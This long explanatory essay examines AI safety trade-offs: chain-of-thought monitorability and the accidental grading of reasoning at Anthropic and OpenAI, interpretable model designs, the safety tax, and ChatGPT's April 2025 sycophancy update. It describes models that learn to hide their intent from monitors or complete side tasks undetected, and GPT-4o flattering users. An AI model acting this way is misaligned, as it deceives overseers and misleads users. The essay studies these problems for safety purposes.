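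There is a safety argument for hiding a model's reasoning from users. If users can read it, the developer comes under pressure to make it "look safe" and to avoid legal trouble, and the easiest way to do that is to grade it. Because of this risk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* makes no recommendation on whether to show users the reasoning, even though visible reasoning would let them spot and report problems. The decision not to grade therefore counts as choosing safety. The decision to hide the reasoning is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would make sacrifices for safety, because hiding it also served the company's commercial interest.

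The announcement also suggests the rule was less strict than it sounds. OpenAI says it integrated its policies for model behaviour into o1's chain of thought by teaching the model its safety rules and how to reason about them, so it did shape what o1's reasoning looked like. On difficult harmful prompts, including attempts to trick the model, the share of safe responses rose from 71.4% for GPT-4o to 93.4% for the early version of o1, and OpenAI partly credits this method. The method is compatible with the rule if OpenAI taught the safety rules by example and then left the reasoning unscored, but the announcement does not say whether it did.

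### Anthropic's three incidents

By 2026 Anthropic had a similar rule. It wrote in April that it does not train its models against monitors that read the chain of thought, but it listed exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a technical error had let the code that computes rewards see the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which score how good a response seems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were already on the market.

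Anthropic redacted part of this passage to protect its intellectual property, and the rest does not explain how staff found or fixed the error. The company said it did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. Two of its tests are relevant, though neither isolates the error's effect. In one, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance in mathematics, so the model was not hiding useful information in its choice of words. In the other, the model had to carry out a side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic considered it plausible that the error had some effect on such abilities, but Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, which could explain the increase by itself.

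*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, lists two precedents for the error. A separate technical error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to grading in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this. Anthropic had not decided on a rule in the Opus 4 case, while in the two later cases it had one and broke it by mistake.

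Anthropic depended less on the rule than OpenAI did. It wrote that reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful intent in general. Redwood Research accepts that the risk report does not rely heavily on doing so, and therefore does not treat the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic was harsher about the errors it had found in developing Mythos Preview, in training and elsewhere. It judged them harmless for this model but wrote that they showed "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models."

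### OpenAI's disclosure

Redwood's article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. In March 2026, as The Decoder reported, OpenAI had reaffirmed its commitment not to put direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models. In May it disclosed that it, too, had broken the rule. OpenAI had built a system to detect such grading automatically, and a scan of past training runs showed that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models.

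The fullest outside assessment is Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The affected grader scored about 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. GPT-5.4 Instant, a companion model, was also affected.

OpenAI checked for damage more thoroughly than Anthropic had reported doing. It compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that did not, and found no measurable difference in the rewards they gave. Its monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. Retraining GPT-5.4 Instant did not affect the score, but OpenAI did not repeat the much more relevant test on GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also deliberately graded reasoning in several experiments. In all but one, the grading covered more samples than in any released model, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured did not change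 substantially. Baker's model, by contrast, had learned to hide its intent under a penalty aimed directly at misbehaviour. The results probably differed because the strength and target of the penalty matter, as well as the number of samples.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that serious damage was unlikely. Its reviewer said the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the news had caused him. The remaining doubt is about effects too small or too rare for the tests to detect. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning may disagree in 3% of cases because their instructions differ slightly, so the comparison could miss a 1% effect from seeing it. If the whole training run used ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood's guess, that effect would be equivalent to fully grading the reasoning on 1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens.

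A rare admission could disappear in this way. In Redwood's example, the model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks it down only in those. That would be 15 attempts in a million overall (Redwood's own figure is ten times too high). The model could learn to stop mentioning the desire while the monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%. If it had, a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful action, but the developer would have lost an early sign that the model had bad goals and would be less likely to look for them.

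How reassuring this is depends on how much readers trust OpenAI. The company showed Redwood a draft and added answers to Redwood's most important questions, but some claims still rest on evidence it did not share. Redwood finds the post "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who assumes that OpenAI would pick its evidence selectively. In April OpenAI had released part of its set of monitorability tests, but outsiders still cannot repeat the investigation without the full reasoning, which the company hides.

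### What it takes to keep the rule

Neither company reconsidered the rule after these incidents. Both had chosen the safer option but failed to carry it out, which calls for a different remedy than choosing the riskier option would. A firmer commitment would not have stopped code from passing the wrong text to a grader.

Carrying out the rule would have taken little work. Redwood Research, which calls its account of events inside Anthropic wild speculation, estimates that one person could have noticed the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that a couple of weeks' work would have produced a process that caught most such errors before training. A simple calculation supports the first estimate. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has about a 99.98% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰). The smaller error would have been much harder to find.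 At a rate of 0.01%, the same sample has only a 1% chance of including a case, and an auditor would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance.

Software can do this better than people. Redwood suggests taking recorded attempts, changing only the reasoning and checking whether the reward changes. If it does, the reasoning must be reaching the grader. OpenAI's scanner is the only lasting safeguard that either disclosure clearly describes, and Redwood thinks it may well solve this particular problem at OpenAI.

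Following the rule costs little, so the lapses are harder to excuse, but it is also unlikely that anyone broke it to save money. Redwood guesses that many teams at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. Rapid development and handing more of the work to AI systems both make such gaps more likely.

### Pressure that nobody intends

Training influences a model's reasoning even when no grader sees it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give agreeable answers can make its reasoning more agreeable too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models put much less of their thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, and that the accidents are not the main reason. He thinks Claude does not distinguish sharply between thinking and answering, and so carries habits from one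 into the other.

Human raters can also put pressure on the reasoning. If they see it while comparing answers, it may affect their preferences, and a reward model trained on those preferences will reproduce them even if it is never given the reasoning. Length limits make a model leave things out. OpenAI adds that a model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low-scoring answers.

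An accident in training one model can also affect later models that the developer trains correctly, because models inherit habits from their predecessors. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic had it imitate transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the earliest models in that line had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also selected some of the transcripts with filters that could see the reasoning, which was the other exception to its rule.

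Training pressure on the reasoning is hardest to prevent when developers use the reasoning as intended, to catch misbehaviour. When a monitor detects cheating, engineers fix the task and train again. Over many rounds, they remove the kinds of cheating that show up in the reasoning and leave those that do not. Anthropic tries to limit this by keeping its monitors and audits separate from fixing problems. When a monitor detects a problem, staff build a simple test that recreates it, test fixes against it, and write the training material separately. For Mythos Preview, they added tasks that penalised destructive shortcuts but gave no reward for finishing the job, so that hiding a shortcut better would earn the model nothing. This reduces the pressure but does not remove it, because what the monitors detect still determines what the engineers change.

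Redwood Research thinks both inherited habits and the spillover from graded answers could plausibly matter more than the small share of reasoning that OpenAI graded by accident. It warns activists and company staff not to focus too much on direct grading. Astra's controllability rose steeply during reinforcement learning even though OpenAI was still committed to its rule against grading reasoning.

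## What more transparent models cost, and who has built them

A developer can keep graders from seeing a model's reasoning for very little money. Making a model more transparent than it would otherwise be requires a bigger sacrifice, because the developer gives up computing power or capability for as long as the model is in use.

### Paying for longer reasoning

The simplest option, described in OpenAI's December 2025 study, is to replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. This takes extra computing, which is called the monitorability tax.

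Some invented figures show how the tax arises. The computing a model does per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights it uses. Suppose a large model with 100 billion weights answers a question in 1,000 tokens, and a small one with 25 billion needs 6,000 tokens to do equally well. If one unit is the computing for a billion weights on one token, the large model uses 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 units and the small one uses 25 × 6,000 = 150,000. The small model needs 50% more computing, so the tax is 50%. If it needed only 4,000 tokens, there would be no tax. The monitor also has to process the extra tokens. A monitor with 5 billion weights adds 5,000 units for the large model and 30,000 for the small one, which raises the tax to about 71% (180,000 units against 105,000).

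A company could limit this cost by using the small model only for the riskiest 10% of its work. If all its tasks cost about the same, its bill would then rise by about 7%.

A smaller model can replace a large one that is running at low effort, because the smaller model can catch up by writing more. But when the largest model is itself reasoning at length, there may be no smaller model that can match it, and the developer would have to give up capability instead of money. Frontier developers compete hardest on the tasks that require the largest model to reason at length.

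### A model with most of its connections removed

Longer reasoning gives a monitor more text but doesn't make the computation behind that text any easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the computation itself readable. One of them, Bowen Baker, had led the experiment on punishing bad thoughts.

In an ordinary model, nearly every weight is nonzero. Each neuron, a small unit of computation, connects to many others and takes part in many unrelated tasks. Gao's team forced most of the weights to zero by keeping only the largest ones in each part of the model after each training step. They gradually reduced the number kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't spread an idea across hundreds of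 others, so the model tends to keep separate ideas in separate places.

To measure the result, the team wrote 20 simple Python programming tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, a second program removed as many neurons and other units as it could, freezing each at its average activity, while keeping the model's loss on the task at 0.15 (roughly 86% probability on the right answer). What remained was the circuit for that task. The team counted the connections in each circuit and took the geometric mean across tasks. By this measure, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

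The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and a later layer copies that information to the end of the text. When the researchers deleted only a task's circuit, the model became much worse at the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a failure. Their model computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. They predicted that a very long list would dilute that average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. An overseer of a frontier model would want to predict failures from its mechanism in this way, before anyone has seen them happen.

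The method is still laborious. Tracing each of three circuits by hand took about a day, and the team had picked them because they looked simple. In harder tasks, some ideas remained spread across several units. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

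Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run, as an ordinary model of the same ability. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 million to train would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Hardware is part of the reason. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion on everything else, and a matrix with scattered zeros is poorly suited to the faster method.

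The team expects better software to narrow the gap but not close it, and considers a sparse frontier model infeasible. It also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. It hopes instead to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and use them to help explain ordinary ones. OpenAI therefore never had a sellable sparse model to hold back.

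### Steerling-8B

A less drastic design leaves most of the model unchanged and makes only its last step readable. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model of this type with 8 billion weights. It is a diffusion model, which fills in a block of blanks instead of writing strictly from left to right.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains how Steerling-8B works. In an ordinary model, the top layer produces a vector *h*, which the output layer uses to score every possible token. Steerling-8B first rebuilds *h* as a sum of three vectors, *k* + *u* + *ε*. The vector *k* comes from a library of more than 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels, such as Mediterranean cuisine. The vector *u* comes from concepts the model learned on its own during training, and *ε* is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear,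 the score of a token *y* splits exactly into *k*·*W*ᵧ + *u*·*W*ᵧ + *ε*·*W*ᵧ, where *W*ᵧ is the output layer's weights for that token. An engineer can therefore see how much each concept added to the score, and can turn a concept up or down without retraining the model.

In the finished base model, *k* and *u* together account for 87.6% of the size of the scores, and an unexplained remainder accounts for the rest. The explained share includes concepts that nobody labelled in advance. Removing the remainder would have raised the figure to 100% by construction, but Madsen and colleagues kept it because the loss of capability was too large. So even a company whose whole purpose is interpretability chose capability over full transparency here. A summary of the work, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes Steerling-8B as "not a fully transparent model".

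A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model towards labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts driving its decisions. Grading a chain of thought raises the same worry. The design partly answers it, because the contributions add up to the score and changing a concept changes the text. When the researchers turned up randomly chosen concepts in an early version, a judge's rating of how strongly the concept appeared rose from 0.03 to 1.07 on a scale of 0 to 2. But the layers beneath the concepts are as opaque as in any other model. They could select a concept for reasons nobody can read, and any harmful planning would happen there.

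On seven tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%. Six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, and Steerling-8B was about 6 points below their mean of 57.8%. All six used more computing for training, from about twice as much to 16 times as much. The extra computing does not explain the whole gap, because LLaDA 8B, another diffusion model, used only about twice as much as Steerling-8B and scored 61.8%. The gap was wider between versions tuned to follow instructions, where Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% and five comparable models had a mean of 45.4%.

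Some of this gap is unrelated to transparency. Madsen and colleagues blame a badly chosen training schedule and a shortage of mathematics and code in the data, and they recovered part of the loss with extra training. For a fairer comparison, they also trained much smaller models with and without the concept module. The module made predictions slightly worse, and this effect did not grow with scale. The module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's weights and would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's.

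That is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. In the smallest models, the concept library is larger than the rest of the network, which distorts the fitted trend. Steerling-8B did slightly worse than the trend predicted, with a loss of 2.72 instead of 2.61. Measuring directly how much the module hurts performance at that size would require an otherwise identical opaque model with 8 billion weights.

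### How far Rudin's argument carries

Guide Labs was challenging the common belief that a model people can understand must be a weaker one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had attacked that belief in 2019 in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, arguing that people often assume the trade-off without testing it. When the data is a table with meaningful columns, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that American courts use. Her theoretical argument is that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

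There is less reason to expect a simple model among the good ones for language. A word's meaning depends on its context, unlike a column for age, which means the same thing in every row of a table. Predicting the next word also draws on facts, grammar and reasoning. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. If so, no frontier model would be as easy to read as a list of rules.

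Measurements show a very large trade-off between capability and readability in weight-sparse models. The trade-off depends partly on resources, because both improved when Gao's team enlarged a model and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed. Steerling-8B fits Rudin's view better, since its concept module seems to reduce capability only slightly. However, it lets readers understand much less of the computation, and the loss in capability grew when the team tried to remove the unexplained remainder. The size of the loss seems to depend on how much of the computation people insist on being able to read.

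Rudin's other main argument applies well to language models. She distrusted after-the-fact explanations of opaque models because they can be plausible but misdescribe what the model does. Madsen and colleagues make the same complaint about the tools researchers use on language models. A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. A chain of thought has a similar weakness. These problems are a reason to build transparency into models where the tradeoffs are acceptable.

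### The safety tax in reasoning models

Researchers have more directly measured how another kind of safety affects performance, by training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and testing them before and after. For such models, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax narrowly, as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, so there is no tax if performance holds or rises. An earlier survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), assumes a loss in its definition, which says that safety training will "inevitably" sacrifice general performance.

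Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found that safety training greatly reduced reasoning accuracy. They trained three open reasoning models, each with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 safety examples, comparing two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of thought. The table gives each model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, followed by the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully.

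| Model | Before safety training | After SafeChain | After DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59% / 60.4% | 51.52% / 30.8% | 35.35% / 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-32B | 55.56% / 50.7% | 54.55% / 42.1% | 40.40% / 6.3% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.49% / 29.5% | 41.41% / 30.5% | 34.85% / 1.2% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it also wiped out everything the models had gained on GPQA from learning to reason, compared with the 40.40% scored by the model they all started from. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-32B's score by only about one point, but made it only a little safer. It lowered LIMO-32B's score by eight points and made it no safer.

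Huang and colleagues suspected that SafeChain did little damage to DeepSeek-32B because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this explanation. Its method rewrites the safety examples in the style of the model that will be trained on them. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher than after ordinary training on DirectRefusal, and 21.2% higher with another dataset. Reasoning got worse as the examples moved further from the model's own style.

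Two other studies found little or no loss of capability. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains a model to decide whether a request is safe before it starts to reason. On models with 7 and 8 billion weights, this made answers much safer and kept mathematics and science scores about the same. A rival method, R2D, lowered every score on the smaller model. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) steers the model during the first few steps of its reasoning without changing its weights. This largely preserved accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images. A method that cuts the reasoning short instead reduced accuracy by 15% on one model and 17.6% on another, and it would also leave a monitor less to read.

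On this evidence, the survey's "inevitably" is too strong. Much of the drop in scores that Huang's team measured came from crude training data, and better methods avoid most of it. However, these results all come from small open models, and scores in mathematics and science don't show whether a model refuses harmless requests, which customers also notice. It would also be a mistake to expect better methods to similarly reduce the capability lost to transparency. Requiring that people can read a model's computation restricts how it solves every problem, whereas a model can learn to refuse a request without changing how it solves equations.

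### What readable reasoning is worth to a business

Readable reasoning has practical uses that partly offset its drawbacks. Engineers use it to find out why a model ignored an instruction and which weaknesses to work on in the next round of training. They can also search it for signs that a customer is misusing the model. Customers want it for similar reasons, and Willison's complaint about paying for o1's hidden tokens was commercial. The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist moved a task to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its visible reasoning made it much easier to write good prompts, though he did not think the model was any smarter.

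Whether a transparent model is worth its higher price depends on how the customer uses it. Suppose a project needs $1,000 of computing and a transparent model would add 50% to that cost. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, the model would have to save five hours of debugging to justify the extra $500, which is plausible. A service that answers millions of questions might need $1 million of computing, so the model would have to save 5,000 hours. The developer also has to weigh the competitive concern that OpenAI cited when it hid o1's reasoning.

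A more basic problem with relying on the market is that customers can't easily tell reasoning good enough for debugging from reasoning an overseer could use to detect deception, so they have little reason to pay extra for the second. Debugging an honest mistake requires reasoning that is roughly right most of the time, while detecting deception requires reasoning that stays informative even when the model is deceptive. Commercial demand will probably keep some readable text in AI products, but it only weakly protects monitorability.

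### Whether a frontier developer has accepted a weaker model

No frontier developer is publicly known to have released a more transparent model instead of a stronger one, knowing how much performance it would lose. OpenAI published its weight-sparse models for other researchers to study. Guide Labs released Steerling-8B as a working model, but the company is not a frontier developer and had no stronger model of its own to withhold.

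The closest that developers have come to trading capability for transparency is the rule against grading the chain of thought, which OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted. The rule may have made their models less capable, or given the companies less control over how the reasoning reads, but neither has published a measurement of the loss. OpenAI's extra monitoring of Astra does use more computing power, but it doesn't affect the model's abilities. Companies also sell small models that reason at length, but mainly because these models are cheap.

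OpenAI may have considered a smaller model with longer reasoning instead of Astra and found that it would need too much extra compute, or that no smaller model came close to Astra's capabilities. It has not published a comparison of Astra with such a model.

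## Training ChatGPT on users' approval in April 2025

An update can make a model less safe even when all of the developer's own metrics improve. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter its users. Fortune reported that when one person claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", it replied that this was "incredibly powerful". Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or useful. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

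### How users' ratings entered the training

In the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), came out on May 2 and explains how feedback shaped the model. To update ChatGPT, the company trains the model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. Several reward signals score each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and the weight of each signal affects what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

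These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people can rate an answer before they know whether it is right. Someone who asks about a business plan can tell at once whether the reply is encouraging, but may not find out for months whether it was right. OpenAI concluded that ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not say what the primary signal measures or how much weight the ratings had.

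Invented figures can show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the total score, the candid answer gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74 and the flattering one 0.69, so training favours the candid answer. Training favours the flattering answer once ratings make up more than 40% of the total; at 50%, it scores 0.75 and the candid one 0.70.

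A threshold like this would also explain why OpenAI missed the problem. Besides training on users' approval, the update changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. If three changes each shifted 15% of the weight towards agreeable answers, the model would stay candid with any two of them but not with all three.

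OpenAI was already training GPT-4o on another measure of approval, users' choices between two answers. ChatGPT collected these choices millions of times a day, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Early versions that relied heavily on them were hardly better at science or reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare models. Some staff warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them because users liked the results.

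### The launch decision

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on a small share of users. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Four employees described this to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former staff for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour also "generally looked good".

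Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, raised the objection. The team tries out new models by hand in what the company calls a "vibe check". It said HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and validated users in over-the-top language.

Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the channel was separate from the formal testing. Even so, the managers who made the decision probably had access to a clearer warning than OpenAI's account suggests.

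OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could block the launch. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. The risk of sycophancy was already well known. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues had found that larger models more often repeat a user's preferred answer.

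OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users in the trial liked the model. The riskier version looked better on every metric OpenAI was tracking, and the only evidence against it was the testers' judgement. This case therefore differs from one in which a developer knowingly accepts worse performance for the sake of safety, or refuses to.

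The trial results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model to win users' approval and then treated that approval as a reason to release it. The trial could show that people liked HH, but not whether its answers were good for them. It was also poorly suited to finding rare harm. If an update seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a trial with 50,000 people would include half a case on average. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time, it would harm 5,000.

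OpenAI could have kept the previous version for a few weeks while it built the missing test, which would have let it measure what made the testers uneasy. The main drawback would have been delaying the update's improvements and the valuable extra use it brought. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that one person who worked on the model called the increase in engagement from user signals a "wow" bump. Some testers' doubts will be mistaken, so a company can't let every doubt stop a launch indefinitely, but a short delay to investigate one is much easier to justify.

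### Five days from release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users complained almost immediately, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

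In its second account, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. If OpenAI had followed that rule in April, the Model Behavior team's objection could have stopped HH's release. The company also said it would test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates.

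But OpenAI had made a second choice, which it did not discuss in either account. The version it restored, GG, dated from late March and was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. This choice is better evidence of the company's priorities than the original launch, because by then OpenAI knew about the problem and still accepted some sycophancy to keep a more capable model.

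### Harm to users and the lawsuits

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for less than a week, so it cannot explain most of a pattern that the reporters describe as lasting through the spring and summer. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and killed himself in April.

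These cases do not show how common such harm is, or how often the chatbot caused it. OpenAI estimated after August 2025 that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Many of them might have been ill anyway, and the estimate includes no comparison with similar people who don't use a chatbot. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but people who are already distressed may also use it more.

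Courts have not settled the question either. California has coordinated 12 lawsuits over ChatGPT. The lawyers' motion discusses eight of them, and five of those concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case about a man who killed his mother and then himself. The judge ruled on whether the case overlapped too much with others in state court and did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Eight states sued in October 2026, alleging in part that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that reinforce dangerous beliefs. The allegations were unproven in court when the states filed, as Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet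 another legal challenge* (2026) notes.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It argues that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. Even if the families win, the verdicts may establish little about the April update, because most of what is known about these cases concerns GPT-4o over a much longer period.

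### The attempt to retire GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and described it as "less effusively agreeable". Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the child-safety group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations. But many users found it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

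OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). A small group of users begged Altman to keep it. One wrote that every model could say "I love you" but "only GPT‑4o made me feel it" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it had considered such preferences when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it let users set how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot should be.

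By October 2025, OpenAI was also worried about losing users. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, with Google catching up, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", although OpenAI had blamed a signal of this kind in May for the April failure.

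Following Altman's instruction would not necessarily repeat the mistake. According to Low, OpenAI says it has changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review. Outsiders can't check the balance because the company doesn't publish how much weight it gives each reward signal.

### Measuring sycophancy

OpenAI followed up on part of what it had promised. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, notes that GPT-5's system card describes a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that changes to GPT-5 had reduced by 65% the share of replies that fell short of its mental health guidelines. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI wrote the guidelines and measured the results itself.

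Research on other models suggests the problem is widespread. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which AI systems validated users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* article that found that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. If that holds for ChatGPT, OpenAI may find it hard to restore the warmth people missed without bringing back some of the flattery.

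It is also hard to say when a model has passed a sycophancy test. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and found that current research does not evaluate how people perceive the answers. Results can differ between measures. For example, a model might stand by a correct fact when a user disputes it and still praise the same user's terrible business plan. Even with a launch test for one kind of flattery, OpenAI would therefore still have needed Model Behavior's vibe check.

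### Whether fast correction is enough

In OpenAI's defence, the company found the fault, reduced it and removed it in five days. OpenAI argues that tests will never catch everything and that real use helps reveal subtle problems. Willison (2025), who had criticised OpenAI's first account of the fault as thin, was delighted with the second and compared it to a good report on a service outage. A company can quickly reverse a chatbot update, so it can reasonably accept more risk than with a release it could not take back.

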